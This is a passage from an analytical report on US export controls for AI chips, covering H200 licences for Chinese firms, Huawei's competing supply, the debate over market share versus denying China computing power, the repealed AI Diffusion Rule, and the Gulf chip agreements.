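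The choice of buyers was as controversial as the total. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have links to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the approved total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that the share was "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review.

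The approvals do not necessarily break the January rule, which excludes military users as BIS defines them. The Pentagon's list is separate and does not by itself block an export. The Commerce Department replied that the rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants. The rule does require more paperwork, but Biden's officials had doubted that anyone could keep civilian and military users in China apart. To approve 150,000 chips for Tencent, officials had to believe either that the certificates could keep them apart or that the risk was worth taking.

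The House Foreign Affairs Committee also accused Nvidia of asking to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries in some sales, though the committee's press release did not name them. Nvidia answered that its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

### What China let in

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to depend less on American technology.

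Chinese officials limited purchases of the H200 but did not ban them outright. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For inference, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first. This division gave companies access to the H200 for training, where Chinese chips still lagged behind it, and left the large and growing inference market to domestic suppliers.

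The first notable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that China, like the US, was now judging imports case by case, and that each company had to keep most of the chips the US allowed it to buy outside the mainland. He put the US limit at up to 100,000 chips per company. The committee's later figure for Tencent was higher.

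Many of the chips apparently went no further than Hong Kong. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a licence for China can cover a delivery there. But Hong Kong has its own customs system, and goods still need permission to enter the mainland. An exporter can therefore meet the American requirements for a sale while the chips are still awaiting Chinese approval. Using them in Hong Kong is not much of an alternative, because the city lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

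By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had by then obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered mainland China by indirect routes.

| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
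| BIS approved in the same period | 879,000 | AsiaOne |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 (two unnamed people) | AsiaOne |
| China's possible limit on imports, July 2026 | under 200,000 (press report) | AsiaOne |
| Delivered to each of several internet companies | about 10,000 (unnamed source) | AsiaOne |

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, which is 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. If that revenue had covered all 600,000, each chip would have sold for $4,000, far too little for an H200. Kessler's statement in July also covered Hong Kong, so nearly the whole stockpile would have had to arrive within four months. Nvidia may have delivered chips that it had not yet counted as sold, or the two people may have overstated the number.

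Prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell there, were priced at more than 20 million yuan.

Chinese companies were also ordering chips that fell below the American limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October. Each card is much weaker than an H200, but the size of the orders suggests that those limits may affect China's total supply of computing power more than the H200 licences do.

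### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

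Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to stop shipping. If the reports were right, Hong Kong already held at least three times as many chips as China was prepared to let in, so Nvidia had little to gain by sending more. Pressure in Washington was also rising, and Nvidia, under scrutiny over chip smuggling, might have preferred not to be shipping to Tencent when the committee published its records two days later.

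Whatever the reason, Nvidia made the announcement while its American licences were still available. Two days later, the Commerce Department still cited the January rule as the basis for its H200 policy. The US government had gained less from the arrangement than Trump's 25% might suggest. If the tariff applied to the full value of the $2.4 billion in sales, the Treasury collected about $600 million.

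## Does the market-share argument hold up?

When BIS opened the way for H200 sales, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. David Sacks had also argued publicly for selling American chips widely. Outside government, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, have made fuller versions of the argument.

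### The case for selling

ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* accepts that China wants to replace American chipmakers, first at home and then abroad, and that export rules cannot keep China dependent on American chips forever. The realistic aim is to delay that replacement. Sales to China give American companies revenue to spend on research, while denying Chinese chipmakers the chance "to build local scale". Scale matters because designing a chip costs a great deal before the first sale, and a company with more customers can spread that cost over more chips.

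In spring 2025, after the government halted H20 sales, ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* had made the related argument that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to switch suppliers and a protected market to switch to. Its main evidence is Huawei's Ascend line. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019, Huawei had moved production to mainland China by 2022, and analysts expected the 910C of 2025 to match Nvidia's H100 at 60% to 70% of the cost.

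However, ITIF wanted to keep the controls on chipmaking machines because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Under that policy China could buy American chips but would struggle to make its own, so ITIF's argument was about security as well as trade.

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the country is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He did not explicitly ask to sell to China, but earlier in the year he had told the Associated Press that Nvidia held about 95% of China's market before the controls and was "competing just fine" (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026).

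The market-share argument justifies chip sales to China only if Huawei is a credible alternative for Chinese developers and American sales take business from it. Using Nvidia's chips must also keep those developers tied to Nvidia's software, and the revenue must pay for research that Nvidia would otherwise not do. Finally, the chips must be too weak or too few to end the US lead.

### How much can Huawei supply?

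Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the approvals for Tencent, estimated Huawei's output in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations just after Trump's H200 announcement in December 2025. He multiplied each chip's performance, taken from Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps, by assumed production. Because nobody outside Huawei knew how many chips it made, he used a median case, which assumed 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, and a high case, which doubled both numbers. Even in the high case, Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

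Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, instead estimated Huawei's output of Ascend chips by adding up how many each of its likely memory sources could support. The total for 2026 was 1.5 million chips. About 1.07 million of these are Ascend 950s, each with roughly half the processing power of an H100, and 430,000 are older 910Cs with about 80%. Together they equal some 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year equals 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is therefore just under 4%, or about 6% at the upper end of Epoch's range.

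The researchers acknowledge that part of this estimate is speculative. They inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But excluding the smuggled memory would lower the estimated number of chips by only about 15%.

The two studies agree closely on Huawei's share, although McGuire's median case put the number of chips too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches the figure in McGuire's deliberately aggressive case and is four times what the Commerce Department had predicted for China that June. Supporters of sales can fairly say that Washington underestimated Huawei, but the mistake had little effect on the comparison with Nvidia, because Nvidia's output is so much larger.

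ITIF's account of the Ascend line also leaves out where many of the chips came from. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the 910C contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processors in 2023 and 2024. So the 910C is evidence partly that Huawei got around the controls and only partly that it learned to do without foreign suppliers.

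Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips this year contain Chinese-made memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Factories seem to be a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated in September 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Huawei could therefore grow quickly if Chinese companies learned to make enough memory. Even then, on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

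The table compares individual chips. The figures for the Ascends and the B300, Nvidia's leading Blackwell chip, come from specifications that Epoch AI and McGuire published.

| Chip | Maker | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | about 2,400 | about 4 (reported) |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | about 8,000 | 4 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 12,600 | 3.2 |
| H200 | Nvidia | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
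| B300 | Nvidia | about 54,000 | 8 |

Huawei's newest chip has a lower TPP than the one before it. According to Epoch AI, Huawei chose smaller processors because SMIC's less mature production lines spoil too many large ones. Huawei's Ascend chips also perform worse in use than on paper. McGuire cites DeepSeek's researchers, who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200.

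Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960, bringing it to about the H200's level. McGuire expected that chip at the end of 2027, but in September Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei had moved the training version forward by three quarters. If Huawei keeps to the new schedule, the H200 could lose its lead in rated performance in early 2027, a little over a year after BIS agreed to consider its export.

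### Would Nvidia take business from Huawei?

Chinese companies that bought American AI chips in 2026 did not reduce Huawei's sales, because Huawei could sell everything it made. According to Peddie, the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Huawei expected its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, all three of which BIS had cleared to buy the H200. While that shortage lasts, an H200 sold to Tencent mostly adds to China's computing power, because Huawei can sell its Ascend chips to other customers.

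ITIF could answer that orders also pay for growth, since Huawei can charge more and help its memory suppliers expand when its order book is full. This is plausible, but Huawei and its suppliers also have money from other sources. ITIF itself lists Chinese government chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. The first fund came eight years before Biden's controls. An industry with that much state support would probably survive if Nvidia took some of its sales.

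China's own curbs on the H20 and H200 also limited Nvidia's sales there. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in China by June, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that domestic suppliers were likely to gain more ground. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China, although the company conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Nvidia therefore lost much of its Chinese market while the US government was willing to let it sell.

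Supporters of sales can reasonably reply that the damage came earlier. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, despite the first two state funds, and the sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 showed Chinese buyers how easily Washington could cut them off. But if lifting the controls cannot reverse the change they set off, this is a better argument against imposing them in 2022 than for relaxing them in 2026.

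Some critics misjudged China too. McGuire thought its refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington then offered a much better chip, and China restricted that as well. Chinese officials may have been holding out for Blackwell, but it seems more likely that they wanted a domestic industry badly enough to accept less computing power for a time. If so, allowing sales helps Nvidia's market share less than ITIF hopes and helps Chinese labs less than McGuire feared.

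### The pull of CUDA

Developers rarely program a GPU directly. They use software that turns their instructions into operations the chip can carry out efficiently, and for Nvidia's chips that software is CUDA. Over the years, engineers have tuned a great deal of AI code to it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. A company that switches to CANN has to adapt its code, which often runs more slowly until its engineers find and fix the new faults.

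DeepSeek's experience suggests that this can be a serious obstacle. Epoch AI reports that the company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs generally still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, which supports the claim that sales would keep at least some developers on CUDA.

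The best evidence for the market-share argument comes from what Chinese labs do when they cannot get Nvidia chips. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed their weaknesses. Epoch AI thinks export controls could start the same process at Huawei. As Chinese labs move work to Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults in its CANN software, Huawei fixes them, and the next lab has an easier time. This does not depend on Huawei producing as many chips as Nvidia, since a few demanding customers can find most of the faults. By October 2025, developers in China had begun running capable open models on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and training some models on them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

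Huawei is also trying to make the switch easier. It has published much of CANN's code and added hardware to the Ascend 950 that supports the way CUDA programs run. But Epoch AI still judges CANN to be years behind.

H200 sales could slow this process, though probably less than their supporters hope. Chinese officials want companies to use domestic chips for inference, so Huawei would still learn from much of that work. The sales would do most to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips for training, which is the work they find hardest to move to Huawei's Ascend chips. Training is also where an H200 does most to help a Chinese lab build a better model.

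It is also unclear how useful the dependence would be. The United States might hope to use it as leverage by threatening to stop sales, but chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working, and the threat gives the Chinese government another reason to support Huawei. Dependence would be more useful if it caused the delay that ITIF has in mind, by keeping Chinese engineers from improving CANN for a few more years.

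### Does Nvidia need the money?

China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, licensed chip sales there brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. That total was double the figure from a year earlier.

Nvidia's operating expenses for the quarter, which include research, were $9.2 billion, and it returned about three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). With that much cash to spare, Nvidia is unlikely to be giving up research projects for lack of Chinese revenue.

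Chinese demand may not add much revenue while supply is short. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a sale to China largely replaces a sale to someone else. The January rule's supply conditions were meant to prevent this, but they also limit the gain, because an exporter that complies can offer China only chips that American customers do not need.

ITIF's concern is more convincing over the long term. Spending on AI could fall, and losing what was once a fifth of its market would then hurt Nvidia much more. Smaller American companies have less money to absorb such a loss. But ITIF accepts a similar cost when it supports controls on chipmaking machines. It concedes that these controls impose "real costs" on American and allied toolmakers, which also need revenue for research.

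### How much would the chips help China?

McGuire estimated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could otherwise produce annually until 2028 or 2029. Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, close to the number McGuire assumed, and BIS approved 879,000.

If those 879,000 chips were all H200s, their combined TPP would almost exactly equal Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output. Delivering them would have given China about twice the computing power it could get from Huawei alone. The shipments would have amounted to less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, and less than 8% even when combined with Huawei's output. McGuire can therefore accurately describe them as an enormous gain for China, while his opponents can accurately describe them as a small concession by the United States.

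McGuire cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, which means it doubles about every six months. On that trend, doubling a lab's computing power would move it forward by roughly half a year. That is a real advantage in a close race, but much less than the two to three years McGuire calculated by comparing H200 exports with Chinese chip production.

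All of this assumes that a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs back. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a December 2025 technical paper. However, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rated the United States and its main partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but only level with China in AI models. If Chinese labs can keep up with so few chips, computing power may be less decisive than supporters of denial believe.

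There are other explanations for that parity. Chinese companies rented American chips abroad and bought smuggled ones, so they had more computing power than domestic chip production suggests. Scarcity may also have pushed them to find more efficient methods, as Hugging Face argues. And a company can match a rival's model in tests while lacking the chips to serve as many customers. The Rhodium ratings weaken the simplest case for denying China chips, but they don't show that more chips would make no difference.

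The number of chips each company has matters as well as the total. In McGuire's scenario, four Chinese companies would each have 750,000 H200s, enough for any of them to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest operating at the time. The chips that BIS approved for Tencent would have been enough for one a little over half the size of Colossus, though few had arrived by August.

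The need to keep the chips weak also conflicts with the need to attract buyers. The H20 was fairly safe to sell as far as training was concerned, but Huawei's Ascend 950DT now has more than three times its TPP and similar memory bandwidth. Apart from CUDA, a Chinese company has little reason to choose the H20. The H200 is still powerful enough to compete, but that power also means it adds far more to China's computing capacity than the H20 does. As Huawei improves, Washington would have to keep approving stronger chips to hold the market, whether or not it thought them safe.

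To deal with the danger, ITIF would bar sales to organisations on US security blacklists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and make other Chinese buyers wait six or twelve months after a new chip's release. The ban would have been stricter than the administration's policy, blocking the 31% of BIS-approved chips that went to four companies on the Pentagon's list. But a twelve-month wait would have allowed sales of the B200, a Blackwell chip released in late 2024, by the end of 2025, when Trump was still refusing to allow Blackwell chips into China.

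Sales to China could even reduce American companies' market share elsewhere. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies have built few large AI data centres overseas because they lack chips. With H200s at home, they could send Huawei's Ascends abroad. The January rule restricts where American chips go but not where Huawei's go, although BIS's 2025 guidance may discourage some foreign buyers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

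### Who benefits from each view?

Nvidia has an obvious interest in the market-share argument, and it has had good access to decision-makers. On 3 December 2025, while the industry was lobbying for limited sales to China, Huang met Trump and, separately, Republican senators (Fortune, 2025). Trump announced the H200 decision five days later. John Kennedy, a Republican on the Banking Committee, skipped the senators' meeting because he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on chip sales (Broadband Breakfast, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*).

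Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a statement published by the committee that Huang had declined to testify at a public hearing in June 2026 but found time for a private dinner with Republican senators. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice when he was briefly out of his job as chief executive later that year. Officials therefore heard a great deal from one of the parties that stood to gain, though this doesn't prove that lobbying changed the policy.

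Support in Congress for the market-share argument had weakened by December 2026. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that the AI race "is not simply about market share".

Some American companies also profit from the controls. American AI developers compete with Chinese labs for customers and with Chinese companies for Nvidia's limited supply of chips, so they gain in both when BIS refuses a licence. American cloud companies gain as well, since they were spending about seven times as much as their Chinese rivals on AI data centres when McGuire wrote. These companies can sincerely believe that refusing licences protects the country and still profit from it.

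Several of the critics have a professional stake. McGuire and David Feith are both former officials. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) defended the controls as important to America's economic and military advantages. Epoch AI thanks Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's rules, for comments on its study, but it has published the model behind its estimates, so sceptics can test other assumptions. Huang's 2025 remark that China was "right behind us" is harder to check, and Huang benefits when Washington takes Huawei seriously.

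### What evidence would settle it?

Chinese companies' orders would be the most direct evidence. If Tencent or ByteDance received large numbers of H200s and then bought fewer Ascends, American sales would be taking business from Huawei. If their Ascend orders did not fall, the H200s would only be adding to China's computing power. H200 deliveries in 2026 were too small to show either, and Huawei's expected sales growth of 60% is hard to interpret because Beijing was steering buyers towards the company.

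Researchers could test the software argument in a similar way, by comparing Chinese labs that have plenty of Nvidia chips with labs that don't. If the labs without them began training leading models entirely on Ascends, the controls would be helping Huawei overcome CUDA, as ITIF fears. If those labs fell steadily behind, the controls would be working largely as intended. Researchers would have to account for rented and smuggled chips, which companies have good reason to hide.

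The answer may also change with China's supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI relies on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, will increase its production of wafers for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. If it does, Huawei may no longer be able to sell every chip it makes, and Nvidia could start to take customers from it. If CXMT falls well short, American chips will continue to meet demand that Huawei cannot.

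## How did policy toward the rest of the world change?

The argument for selling chips to preserve American market share is easier to defend outside China. Officials under both Biden and Trump wanted other countries to use American chips, but disagreed about how closely to control sales. A week before leaving office, Biden's officials published the AI Diffusion Rule, a single set of rules for the whole world. Trump's officials refused to enforce it and instead negotiated with individual governments, mostly in the Gulf.

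### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Before the rule, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to China and several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states. The rule extended the licence requirement worldwide, with exceptions, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. How much a buyer could get depended on where it was located and where it was headquartered.

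| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No licence or cap for companies based there |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | A cap for each country, with separate allowances for small orders and approved data centres |
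| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial |

BIS capped each country in the middle group at a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. That was equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or fewer than 15,000 of the newer B300s, at about 54,000 each. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

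Small orders did not count towards the cap. A university or company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which would have covered most buyers that were not building large data centres.

Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, which would give them standing permission like that held by foreign-owned chip plants in China. They would have to secure their buildings and networks, vet staff, report on their chips and limit their reliance on suppliers from arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies a year to meet some of these requirements, according to its *Advanced Compute Resources*.

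A validated company from the middle group could buy up to about 320,000 H100s over roughly two years for data centres in a given country. BIS required American companies to keep at least half of their worldwide AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have installed up to 70,000 in India and 70,000 in the UAE.

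### Why the location of computing power mattered

Biden's officials cared where AI chips were located because they worried about who would control the largest data centres. A data centre can serve customers thousands of kilometres away, and Gulf states could offer cheap energy, quick permits and a great deal of capital, so AI companies short of electricity had good reasons to build there. But a host government can seize a building or cut off its power, and its intelligence services may be able to access the models inside.

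The caps would have left the middle group of countries with plenty of computing power for ordinary use while keeping the largest clusters outside them. When BIS issued the rule, xAI's Colossus already had about 100,000 H100s, twice the basic cap for a whole country.

BIS also restricted exports of model weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless they had published the weights for anyone to download. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could have used such models in most countries if they met security standards.

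By a rough calculation, 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would complete 10^26 operations in about two months. A country that pooled its whole allocation could therefore have trained an advanced model, large enough to fall under the control on model weights. The caps would still have kept it well behind the leading developers, whose clusters were growing quickly.

The control on model weights never applied in practice, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on AI models, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced ones for nearly three weeks.

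Biden's officials also presented the rule as a way to spread American technology. The White House said the world's AI should run "on American rails", and Marco Rubio said something very similar about Trump's Action Plan six months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". A foreign company that accepted American security standards would have gained a predictable supply of chips, which matters because companies planning data centres have to commit money years before the chips arrive.

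### The objections

Nvidia and Oracle opposed the whole rule. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, complained that officials had written more than 200 pages in secret, and argued that controlling widely available technology would weaken American companies without improving security. Ken Glueck of Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, predicted that the rule would shrink the market for American companies and that Chinese companies would gain much of it.

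Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security standards but wanted the Trump administration to remove the caps. He argued that customers in countries such as Switzerland and India would doubt that they could rely on American supply, and that China would benefit. Microsoft had already said it would spend more than half of that year's $80 billion data-centre budget in the United States, so the requirement to keep half its computing power there was probably not its main worry.

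Governments in the middle group objected to their status as well as the caps. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the close allies. Poland, a NATO member that spends heavily on defence, was left out, and its government protested. The European Commission argued that selling chips to EU countries was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no risk to its security. The division was also awkward for the EU's single market, since a German company might want to put its data centre in Poland.

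Biden's officials replied that most foreign buyers would never approach a limit, and that larger ones could avoid the cap by becoming validated end users. They also doubted that China could supply the chips instead. Gina Raimondo pointed out that the 120-day comment period would let the next administration hear objections and change the rule.

Later evidence mostly supports the caps' defenders on Chinese supply. Huawei could not meet demand even in China in 2026, so it could hardly have equipped dozens of other countries. However, a government that expects to need far more chips by 2030 might start working with a Chinese supplier well before that supplier can replace Nvidia. The caps also treated Portugal as a greater security risk than Spain without explanation. Microsoft's proposal to keep the security standards and drop the caps would have answered the complaint about unequal status, but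 given up most of the control over where the largest clusters were built.

### What BIS stopped enforcing

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. It criticised the burden on companies and the damage to relations with countries that Biden had placed in a second tier. BIS also said it would issue a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

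The decision helped some countries much more than others, because BIS went back to enforcing roughly the same country restrictions as before January. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes that policy. Exporters still needed licences for countries on three US lists covering security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes, though some close partners were exempt. They also needed licences for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

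Poland, Switzerland, India and Malaysia were not on those lists, so most buyers there could now import advanced chips without a licence or a cap. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were on the missile list, so buyers there still needed licences. This helps explain why Trump's best-known chip agreements are with Gulf governments, which needed US permission and had money to invest in return. The United States had much less to offer Switzerland, whose companies could already buy the chips they wanted.

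### Replacements that never came

Officials drafted at least two further rules. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on one that would have required licences for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, because of concern that smugglers were sending them on to China. BIS did not issue it.

A much broader draft became public in March 2026. According to Bloomberg, officials considered a worldwide system with stricter checks for larger orders. Buyers of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced a simple review, and those building larger clusters would have needed clearance in advance. If one company wanted more than 200,000 chips in a single country, that country's government would have had to make security promises and invest in American AI.

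The draft was fairly close to the rule that the administration had condemned, since it applied worldwide and treated small orders more lightly. It differed mainly in that it set no fixed national caps and demanded investment. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft about a week after the report.

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rulemaking, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). That November, BIS formally repealed the rule and began requiring licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Thailand.

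### The agreement with the UAE

Trump announced the largest of the Gulf agreements in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The two governments planned a five-gigawatt AI campus, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, would build the campus with American partners.

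Reuters reported that the preliminary terms would allow the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies operating there would get the rest. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. Biden's officials had wanted to keep the biggest clusters out of such countries, but Trump's were willing to allow them if American companies ran most of the computing and the host paid for matching capacity in the United States.

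Trump's policy toward the UAE built partly on steps Biden's officials had taken. They had pressed G42 to remove Chinese equipment and cut its ties with Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. They also licensed chips for Microsoft's own data centres in the UAE. By November 2025, Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under Biden's licences, and Trump's officials had approved another 60,400. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s in total processing performance (TPP), roughly half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE, excluding any validated data centres.

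In the same month, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, each approval was equivalent to nearly 120,000 H100s. That was more than twice the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a country, but well below the 320,000 H100s that a validated company could eventually have bought. The approvals in Trump's first year were therefore not obviously more generous to the two Gulf companies than Biden's rule might have been.

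The larger change came on 10 July 2026, when BIS stopped requiring licences for advanced chips going to UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Eight American companies received the same treatment in the UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Exports to anyone else in the country still need a licence, and the exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the approved list.

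G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean moving a headquarters, selling shares to Americans or simply registering a new parent company, and each would give the US government a different degree of control.

BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, which total over $1 trillion according to the Federal Register. It also moved the country into an export-control group that otherwise consists of NATO members and other allies. According to Freifeld, the UAE is the only country in that group outside the multilateral export control regimes. Freifeld also quotes a former Commerce official as saying that the new status ends debate within the administration over licences for companies such as G42. Some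 officials had opposed those licences because G42 might serve Chinese customers.

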